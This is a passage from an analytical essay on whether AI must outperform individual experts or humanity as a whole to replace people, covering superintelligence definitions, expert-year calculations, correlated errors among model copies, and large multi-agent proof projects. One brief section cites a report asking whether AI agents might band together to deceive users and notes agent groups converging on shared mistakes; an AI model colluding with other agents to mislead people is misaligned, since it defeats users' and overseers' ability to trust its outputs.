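Petter Holme, who studies networks and counts Evans and his colleagues among his role models, is unconvinced by their essay. Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, points out that groups can make people stupider as well as cleverer. As evidence he mentions the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns on academic research. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to its present state of knowledge and collective stupidity now cancels it out. In that case, AI agents that learned from us and organised themselves like us would get stuck where we are stuck.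 Holme says nobody knows whether this is so. He would prefer to stop arguing from analogies with human society, which future AI may not resemble, and he distrusts promises of imminent breakthroughs from people with vested interests. (All three authors of the essay list a Google research team among their affiliations.)

Diminishing returns are poor evidence of stupidity, since research also slows once people have solved the easier problems. Holme's warning about analogies is a better argument, and it also counts against Rodriguez Louro and Rodger. Even if human intelligence depends entirely on society, we can't infer from this what machine intelligence must depend on. And if large groups of people waste much of their ability, as Holme argues, outperforming humanity as a whole may be easier than it sounds.

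### Replacement at the margin and of the whole

Employers deciding whether to use AI have no reason to ask whether it outperforms humanity. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, a mathematician imagined an administrator choosing between AI and a postdoctoral researcher. That administrator has to judge only which would do more for the department at the price, assuming everyone else stays. Economists call this a comparison at the margin, because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Neither a newly hired chemist nor an AI has to outperform humanity to replace a chemist who has retired.

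Replacing people one at a time can still give a different result from replacing all of them. Suppose that ten people work in a laboratory and each produces one result a month. Any of them can repair the equipment, which takes little time but is essential. An AI produces 1.2 results a month but can't repair anything. Each of the first nine replacements adds 0.2 to the laboratory's monthly output, which rises from 10 to 11.8, and nine people lose their jobs. Replacing the last person reduces output to zero as soon as something breaks. The first nine replacements raised output because a person was still there to do the repairs, so they are no evidence that the laboratory could run without people.

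The collective argument is therefore a sound warning against adding up marginal successes. But it doesn't guarantee that people will keep their jobs, or even that these successes will stop before they cover everyone. Sotala describes how they might continue. A digital mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could hire another digital mind for a task and wait what felt like an hour, or hire a human and wait what felt like a month and a half. Many such choices could produce an economy in which AIs traded almost entirely with one another, even if no one had ever compared AI with humanity as a whole. Sotala takes the idea from J. Storrs Hall, who imagined a community of AIs growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about five billion in a decade. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and the speed advantage applies only to mental work.

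Vinding thought that an AI would have good reason to keep working with people, because most of what people do in the economy is not written down. For example, people learn to turn the right knobs on an oil rig by trial and error, and such knowledge is spread across a whole society. Sotala replied that this kind of knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, at which AI was improving quickly, and that businesses would reorganise themselves to give AI the data it needed. He pointed to Amazon's warehouses, where software arranged the goods in an order that made little sense to people, and the company no longer needed anyone to know where things were. But in 2017 the warehouses still used human workers, who followed the software's directions, so the software had replaced only part of what they knew.

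How much of the argument holds depends on what "replace" means. If it means taking over a task, almost none of it does. A publisher who needs a cover illustration compares one picture with another. It makes no difference that the illustrator learned from centuries of painting, because the AI learned from much of the same painting. For such tasks, AI should be compared with an individual, often the person who would otherwise have done the work, even if that person is not the best alive.

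When the question is whether AI can do a person's job, the collective standard is still too demanding, but the second premise supports a useful criticism of exams and benchmark problems. They test only the parts of a job that a person can do alone in a few hours. A working scientist also referees papers, trains students, notices when a colleague's instrument is out of order and knows whom to ask about it. An AI that passes the exams may not be able to do these things. It should therefore be tested on the whole job, among colleagues, which is still a comparison with one person.

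The conclusion is strongest when applied to the whole process of discovery or creation. An AI that outscored every scientist individually might still depend on people to choose the questions, run the experiments or judge the answers, and tests against individuals would not reveal this. Better evidence would be a group of AIs that kept a field going for years without human help. Such a group would have replaced people in that field even if it achieved less than they had, and would need to match humanity only if the replacement were to involve no loss. For example, if universities stopped paying people to do research, science run entirely by machines could be slower than today's and still be the only science left.

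## What outperforming humanity would require

Testing whether an AI outperforms humanity requires deciding how many people it competes against, how long they have and what tools they may use. Definitions of superintelligence differ on these points, and some specify none of them.

### Definitions that compare AI with individuals

In 1965, I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to this passage. Good's standard is very high, since the machine would have to beat the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at novels, but it compares the machine with one person at a time rather than with humanity as a whole.

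Good expected such a machine to start an intelligence explosion, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. His definition doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it compares the machine with individuals, and teams design computers. Suppose that each of 100 engineers has a 1% chance of solving a design problem this year, and the machine has a 10% chance. The machine outperforms each engineer, but if the engineers succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them solves the problem is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Good needed a machine that outperforms the whole team, at least at designing machines. Chollet's case for the collective view relies on a similar gap between individuals and groups.

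In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the machine with "the best human brains". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he required it to think far better than "humans" in almost every area that matters, which could mean average people, the best people or everyone together. Elsewhere in the book, though, he imagined an AI that first matches a human baseline, later matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence" far beyond that. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book, one of his forms of superintelligence is itself a group of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that splits into parallel parts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the word "superintelligence" for feats that "no human or even collection of humans" can perform.

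In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replaced such phrases with percentages. They rated AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform: at least 50% for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "exceptional" and 100% for "superhuman". Only people who have the skill count, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. They call a system an artificial superintelligence if it reaches the top level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and superhuman but narrow if it does so in a single task. Their example of a narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks better than the world's top scientists.

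This is still an individual standard, because the scale stops at 100%. An AI slightly better than the best chemist alive gets the same rating as one that could do the work of ten thousand chemists.

The result of a percentage-based test depends on which tasks it includes. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks an AI must master and how many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that whoever claims success can choose the tasks and add or drop some afterwards.

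Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks). They would test ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, with private questions the AI has not seen. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the AI's score on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it beats. This should work well in the middle of the range but less well at the top. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, and that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A thousand randomly chosen adults, for example, probably include no leading mathematician. Burnell and colleagues also left creativity out of the ten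 faculties, partly because people disagree about what makes a new work good.

### A research field with ten years to work

In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the top level defined by Morris and colleagues but replaced the individuals with large groups of experts. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must also finish in about a tenth of the time or less, so in a year at most, and be able to do this in virtually every domain that people care about.

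Genewein and colleagues say the group an AI must outperform is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. By their standard, if one brilliant person would do better on a problem than a committee, the AI has to outperform that person.

Genewein and colleagues fixed the experts' technology at its 2010 level because people with better tools achieve more, so the level an AI has to reach would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could meet any challenge by inventing a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough for that, starting from 2010. But it might be enough to build a narrower AI. Between 2010 and the end of 2020, real researchers got as far as a version of DeepMind's AlphaFold that predicted most protein shapes accurately. Experts who had to solve that problem under these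 rules might have done the same, and the AI would then be competing against people with an AI of their own. The choice of starting year also matters, because experts starting in 2026 would have language models and experts starting in 1950 would be much easier to beat.

Tens of thousands of experts are a small fraction of the world's researchers, but humanity rarely puts more than one field to work on a single problem. Outperforming that many experts on one problem is therefore close to outperforming humanity on it. This is less true for science as a whole, because an AI could pass the test with enough chips to outperform any one field but not all of them at once. If universities then dismissed all their scientists, research in most fields would have to wait until the AI had chips available.

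### Counting expert-years

If 20,000 experts work for ten years, they put in 200,000 expert-years. To do as much work in one year, AI running at human speed would need 200,000 parallel copies. At 50 times human speed, it would need 4,000. At 100 times human speed, which *Keep the Future Human* imagines, it would need 2,000.

The cost of running so many copies may soon stop being an obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

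However, the calculation assumes that the work divides perfectly, and research steps often have to happen in order. A chemist can't test a compound until someone has made it. Suppose the longest chain of dependent steps takes the experts eight years. Copies running at 50 times human speed could finish it in about two months. The 200,000 copies at human speed would need eight years, although they supply just as many expert-years.

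Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments either. If two of the ten years go to waiting for cells to grow or instruments to collect data, an AI that runs the same experiments needs at least two years, so it would miss the one-year target even if its thinking were instantaneous. An AI could escape this limit if it needed fewer experiments or could replace some with simulations, but it won't always be able to. Genewein and colleagues accept that digital researchers will have to wait for results. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speedup on virtually all tasks, though they offer the factor of ten only as an illustration.

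Perfect division also assumes that coordination takes no effort. In practice, someone has to split the problem, pass on results and merge them, and Genewein and colleagues expect this burden to grow with the size of an AI group. Real research fields also coordinate badly. Scientists duplicate one another's work and keep results from rivals, so the well-coordinated experts in the definition set a higher standard than any actual field of the same size.

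Finally, the calculation treats all expert-years as equal, but a few scientists account for much of the most influential work. 4,000 copies that each match a typical expert might all miss an idea that one unusual person would have had. A separate problem is how far copies of a single model can divide work among themselves.

### The human obsolescence test

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence by what people can still add. Under this definition, which they call "human obsolescence", an AI is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people.

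Making people obsolete is harder than outperforming them. Let *H* be what people achieve alone, *A* what the AI achieves alone and *T* what they achieve together. The AI outperforms people if *A* is greater than *H*, and makes them obsolete if *T* is no greater than *A*. People can ignore an AI that doesn't help them, so *T* should be at least as large as *H*. An AI that makes people obsolete must therefore at least match them, but an AI can outperform people without making them obsolete. If *H* is 100, *A* is 150 and *T* is 180, the AI outperforms people, but removing them would reduce what is achieved from 180 to 150.

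Genewein and colleagues did not adopt this definition, for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, because people can use AI to extend their abilities. Second, they thought it would mislead readers. Even if people could contribute no intellectual work, someone would still have to use the AI to produce things people find worthwhile, so people would be "far from" obsolete.

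The second reason is a better objection to the name than to the test. Someone who asks for a malaria vaccine and receives one is a customer rather than a medical researcher. If people only said what they wanted, AI would have replaced them as discoverers, even though it still worked for them. It is harder to say whether AI has replaced them if they choose which questions deserve study, because scientists consider that part of their job.

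The obsolescence test is also more practical. Genewein and colleagues concede that their standard, which would require giving 20,000 experts ten years and a set of 2010 computers, leads to "completely impractical benchmarks". For the obsolescence test, a laboratory could give the same problems to many teams of AI agents, add human experts to half of the teams at random, and compare the results. If the experts made no difference, the experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because a larger or better-chosen group might still have made one.

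| Standard | What it measures | Can anyone test it? | Kind of replacement it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Whether AI far surpasses every individual at every intellectual activity | One activity at a time, against leading people | Tasks, and jobs that one person does |
| Bostrom's 2014 definition | Whether AI greatly exceeds "humans" in virtually all domains | Only after someone decides which humans | Depends on that decision |
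| Bostrom's strong superintelligence | Whether AI vastly exceeds all of humanity combined | Not directly | The whole process, in every field |
| Morris and colleagues | The percentage of skilled adults that AI outperforms | Yes, given an agreed set of tasks, though less reliably near 100% | Tasks, and jobs if the tasks cover the whole job |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Whether AI beats tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Not directly | The whole process, one problem at a time |
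| Human obsolescence | Whether people add anything to what AI does alone | On a small scale, by adding people to some AI teams | The whole process, including whether people still have a part in it |

Genewein and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes for testing an AI against all of humanity. AI systems could compete against each other, as chess programs do now that no person can beat them. Researchers could also measure how far an AI advances science in general, but those results would come slowly.

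### Uneven abilities on one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject an assumption common in this discussion, that we can rank all intelligent beings by intelligence. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some tasks yet makes mistakes that few people would make. To give such a system an overall score, someone has to list the kinds of task, measure performance on each and decide how much each counts. They argue that any such choice is arbitrary, and that an equally reasonable one could give a very different score.

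Suppose an AI scores 10 in mathematics and 4 in laboratory work, while a group of people scores 6 in both. If the two subjects count equally, the AI has the higher average, 7 to 6. If laboratory work counts three times as much as mathematics, the people have the higher average, 6 to 5.5.

Some definitions are open to this objection. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. Genewein and colleagues base their general idea of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, which adds up an agent's performance on every task a computer could pose. Each task is weighted by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler tasks count more. Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a guide, and nobody could calculate it exactly. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*,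 Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that measures like this one look neutral but contain judgments about which abilities are desirable. Someone who wants a cure for cancer has no reason to give the most weight to the tasks with the shortest descriptions.

An AI that outperformed people at everything would avoid the problem, because it would come out ahead under any weighting. Good's definition requires this. Bostrom's and DeepMind's require superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so someone has to decide what counts as one domain, such as whether surgery is one or a hundred. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep beating machines at some things for as long as human brains and AI systems work differently. If so, an AI might never surpass humanity at everything, and it would fail the obsolescence test wherever the remaining human abilities were useful.

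Burnell and colleagues partly answer the objection by reporting ten results instead of one. But each result still combines scores from many tasks, so someone has to decide how much weight each task gets. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general". They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are, which still requires a decision about how to count tasks.

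Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a bizarre error doesn't prove that an AI lacks general ability, any more than optical illusions prove that people do. Excellent performance on one kind of task also doesn't show that a system is good at others. For example, language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests cover only certain kinds of puzzle-solving and pattern-matching.

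The objection weakens claims about intelligence in general more than claims about replacement. A drug company doesn't need to know whether an AI is more intelligent than its chemists overall, because it can judge both by the drugs they produce. In other fields, people agree less about what the work is for. If AI proves more theorems than all mathematicians together but people still explain them better, whether AI has outperformed mathematicians depends on how much explanation counts, which mathematicians disagree about.

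## Whether many copies of an AI amount to a collective

A million copies of an expert-level AI may be worth two experts, a couple of thousand or nearly a million, depending on the task. Comparisons in expert-years assume that each copy adds as much as another expert would, but copies of a model share every parameter, while no two chemists have had the same teachers and failed experiments. Copies can give different answers, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random and people can give each copy different instructions and documents. Even so, the copies tend to be right and wrong about the same things.

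### Pooling judgments

Suppose that *n* forecasters estimate next year's wheat harvest and the group takes the average. Each forecaster's error averages zero over many harvests and has variance σ². Any two errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The average then has an error with variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For independent forecasters the variance would be σ²/*n*, so the group is as accurate as this many independent forecasters:

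Effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging forecasts cancels the errors peculiar to each forecaster but leaves the error they share, so a group whose errors correlate at *r* can count as no more than 1/*r* independent forecasters. At *r* = 0.5, ten forecasters count as 1.8 independent ones, and a million as just under two.

Human experts share errors too, since they read the same journals and learn the same methods. If the correlation among them is 0.1, a million experts count as only ten independent ones. On those figures, the million copies are worth a fifth as much as the million experts, a much smaller loss than if the experts were independent.

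Scott Page, who studies complex systems, gives a related identity in *The Difference* (2007). When a crowd averages its members' answers,

Crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the answers

Suppose the right answer is 100. Two chemists guess 90 and 130, and two copies of an AI guess 115 and 117. The copies are better individually, with an average squared error of 257 against the chemists' 500. But the chemists' answers have a variance of 400 and the copies' answers a variance of 1. The chemists' average of 110 therefore has a squared error of only 100, while the copies' average of 116 has a squared error of 256.

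The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't show that variety is always good. Adding wild guesses to a crowd increases the variance, but it also increases the average individual error, often by more.

### Searching for one good attempt

A million copies trying to design a catalyst need only one success. Suppose the quality of each attempt follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and any two attempts have correlation *r*. We can write the quality of attempt *i* as √*r* *Z* + √(1 − *r*) *e*ᵢ, where *Z* is luck that all the copies share on that problem and *e*ᵢ is the copy's own luck. The best attempt has the largest *e*ᵢ, which is roughly √(2 ln *n*) for *n* copies. *Z* averages zero over many problems, so the best attempt's average quality is about √(2(1 − *r*) ln *n*). Since (1 − *r*) ln *n* is the logarithm of *n*^(1 − *r*), the copies do about as well as *n*^(1 − *r*)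 independent searchers.

By this formula, a million copies are worth about 1,000 independent searchers at *r* = 0.5. This estimate is a little low, and an exact calculation gives about 2,000. The table shows what a million copies are worth at other correlations.

| Correlation | Independent opinions, when judging | Independent searchers, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
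| 0.1 | 10 | 250,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4 |

Similarity between copies therefore hurts judgment far more than search. Averaging the copies' answers can't remove an error they all share, but a search keeps only the best result. That result is also only modestly worse when the copies are similar. The best of a million independent attempts is on average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.4 when the attempts are correlated at *r* = 0.5.

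This calculation works only if every copy has some chance of an excellent result. If the right catalyst depends on an idea that the model would never produce, a million copies won't find it. Someone also has to recognise the best attempt. A chemist can test a catalyst and a computer can check a proof, but if the copies have to choose the best novel by voting, their shared taste limits the choice.

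### Shared errors

These formulas need a value for *r*, but most studies measure a related quantity, how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this for 349 models on one set of test questions and 71 on another. On one of these sets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one model may be built from another. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so groups of better models may be less varied.

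Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, especially where every model chose the same "wrong" answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it examined had answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 of them did.

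*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and its results show the difference between searching for answers and judging them. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so anyone who could recognise right answers could have got nearly all of them. A majority vote got 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally, which probably explains some of the shortfall.

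### Shared ideas

Models often give similar answers even to questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that allowed random variation. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the others compared time to a weaver. Running several companies' models together therefore adds less variety than one might expect from the number of companies.

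*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison between models and people, using a very simple task. Several models and 100,000 people named ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and the lists were scored on how far apart the words were in meaning. GPT-4 beat the average person, although the more creative half of the people outscored every model on average. But GPT-4 put "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in about 1.4% of theirs. A model's lists can therefore score well individually and still lack variety as a collection. These models are two or three years old, and newer ones may score higher on the individual test.

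A less varied set of ideas can still include the best ones. In *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (2023), Girotra, Meincke and colleagues collected 200 ideas from university students and 200 from GPT-4 for products that college students might buy for less than $50. Online panellists rated how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 most popular ideas. Its ideas were better on average, which more than made up for any lack of variety, consistent with the search formula.

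People can also increase the variety by asking differently. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, told GPT-4 to list short titles first, then go back and make the ideas bolder and more different before describing them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between its ideas fell to 0.255, close to the 0.243 for students' ideas. So *r* isn't a fixed property of a model. It depends partly on how people set up the copies. (Whether people's own work becomes more alike when they use AI is a different question.)

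### Scientists and models at the same task

Most of these tests don't closely resemble scientific work. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, came closer by giving 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models the same problems. The contributors predicted which features of academic papers, such as the share of female authors, would be associated with discussing racial or gender inequality, and explained why. They also predicted which pairs of features would matter in combination. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with a statistical analysis of the papers, and 0 meant agreement no better than chance.

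| Prediction | Average person | Average AI | People pooled | AIs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

On single features connected with race, the average AI did as well as the average person, but pooling raised the people's score by 0.17 and the AIs' by only 0.06. The people's lead on single features persisted when Li and colleagues drew crowds of equal size, so it did not come from having 73 members. The people's predictions and errors were on average 86% more varied than the AIs'. Of the pooled differences in the table, only the one in the first row is statistically clear.

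The third row shows that a large enough individual advantage can outweigh sameness, since the AIs still led after pooling, though by a smaller and less certain margin. In the last row, the people's predictions were far more varied than the AIs', but pooling helped neither group, because nobody knew much about the answer and variety can't supply knowledge that no member has.

The written theories differed even more. Depending on the task, a clustering program put 92% to 100% of the AIs' explanations into dense groups of similar ones, but at most 31.5% of the people's. Expert raters who didn't know the source preferred the AIs' theories, which were longer and had more causal steps, but the additional steps were not associated with better predictions. The human crowd also had blind spots. The share of female authors was among the best predictors of whether a paper discussed race, yet only 18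 of the 98 contributors, human and AI together, correctly picked it.

Li and colleagues suggest that each model has already pooled a great deal of overlapping human knowledge in training, so another model adds less than another scientist does. This matters on the first task, where a single model evidently had not gained all the benefit of pooling. The study covers one topic in social science. Its 25 contributors were different models, and copies of one model would probably vary less.

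### Two enormous proofs

Being alike is not a disadvantage for copies when each does a different part of a job. The largest examples so far come from formalization, which means translating proofs into a computer-checkable language such as Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

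Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. The platform mapped each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so an agent could find a piece that was ready to work on. It stored statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up checking, and described each theorem in ordinary language so other agents could find and reuse it. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, but Peng occasionally told the agents which parts to do first. The agents also had three other mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's argument.

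Copies of an AI that work on different parts of a problem, with different notes in front of them, evidently don't make all the same mistakes, because they can correct one another. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent learned from another that its claim about the coefficients of certain functions was wrong, and gave up the route it had planned. On the fourth day, an agent saw that a step another agent had expected to take days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

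A second run used many more agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a person directing them. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. The run was about nine times as fast as the original and generated a third as much text. But it also had a newer model, a list of 59 milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the number of agents.

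The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, was a larger job. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which ran to some 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents began from a blueprint that, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors.

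The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a claim from 1986 fails for one group, according to Huxiu. Fixing it required a new theorem, which the AI proved with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the classification. The proof used a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

These groups did in weeks what people had expected to take years, so they come close to meeting a collective standard for formalization. The conditions suited them unusually well, since people had already found the proofs and Lean could reject any incorrect piece. Large groups of agents have also tackled open problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 agents that exchanged almost five million messages over 88 hours while proving a result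 about fluid flow, building on the methods of two human mathematicians.

### When more agents help

None of those projects compared an organised group with separate agents using the same amount of computing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) did, in a search for security flaws in software. 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, reports that 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 projects, while independent agents, each with its own section of code, found 21. But the organised group produced about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the sections that the independent agents had to search.

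Organisation here changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they looked. Within the same sections, the two methods needed about the same amount of text per flaw. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also reports this result. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the organised group missed nine of the 21 that the others found.

Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Agents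 in 2025 were worse at coordinating than those that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, so the size of the loss may be out of date.

Groups also have to combine what their members know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, each agent held part of the information needed to pick the best option. 冷眸 reports that even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. Human groups have the same trouble. Stasser and Titus showed in 1985 that they mostly discuss what every member already knows. For an AI, though, giving one agent all the documents is often an easy remedy.

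That remedy is harder to apply when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in four settings where several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped with the shared budget. Scientific communities resemble the arrangement with separate agents, since laboratories compete for grants and credit. A million copies with one employer could avoid some of that conflict, though rivalry is also one reason scientists try different approaches.

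It may even be wrong to count one AI as one voice. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai and colleagues, reports that reasoning models hold something like internal debates. The researchers found a feature inside a small reasoning model that was active when a speaker in a conversation expressed surprise. When they artificially strengthened it, the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. So a model can get some of the benefit of a discussion without any other agents. But every side of the debate draws on the same parameters, so none of them can raise an objection the model couldn't produce.

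Communication can also make agents more alike. In 冷眸's account of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents easily settled on a shared mistake. Making the agents more sceptical suppressed correct objections, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate. A group whose members' errors were nearly independent could thus have highly correlated errors within hours.

One precaution is to keep the agents that check results from seeing what the others have done, much as separating students into pairs preserved different lines of work in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Another is to use a checker that isn't affected by agreement among the agents. Lean rejects a proof with a gap even if a thousand agents vouch for it, although it can't check whether the theorem matches what mathematicians meant. Copies reviewing evidence about a new drug would have no comparable checker, and their unanimous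 verdict might be worth little more than the opinion of one.

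## How AI has done against crowds and whole research fields

People rarely test AI against a crowd, because crowds are hard to assemble. The main exceptions are chess and forecasting, where we can compare one expert, a crowd and AI. Nobody can assemble a whole research field, but testing AI on open problems, which are precisely stated questions that a field has not yet answered, is a partial substitute. AI solved many open problems in 2026, including the most famous one in mathematics.

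### Chess

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a chess game against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had a day to choose a move, and the crowd played whichever move got the most votes. It mostly followed one of its four advisers, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, who collected the best analysis from the online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Krush alone would have had little chance against him, so the crowd evidently gained something from its numbers, though Yudkowsky saw inefficiency in the result.

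Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, played a crowd of more than 143,000 on Chess.com in 2025. The game was a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The crowd forced a draw after 32 moves by checking his king until the same position came up three times. Two games are too few to show whether a champion or a crowd is stronger, but they suggest that the individual and collective standards are close in chess, at least when the crowd is mostly amateurs and decides by vote. A team of the next hundred grandmasters might have done better.

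DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, by playing millions of games against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The best human players had long been unable to beat such programs, and programmers had written a great deal of human chess knowledge into the formula Stockfish used to score positions. AlphaZero therefore surpassed both the best human player and the accumulated theory of the game.

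Human players have since learned from AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) picked out ideas in its play that seemed to be missing from human games and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions of the same kind than before. Chess theory now includes some of what AI found, so it is no longer a purely human benchmark for AI.

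### Forecasting

Questions about the future make a good test because the answers can't be in any model's training data. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

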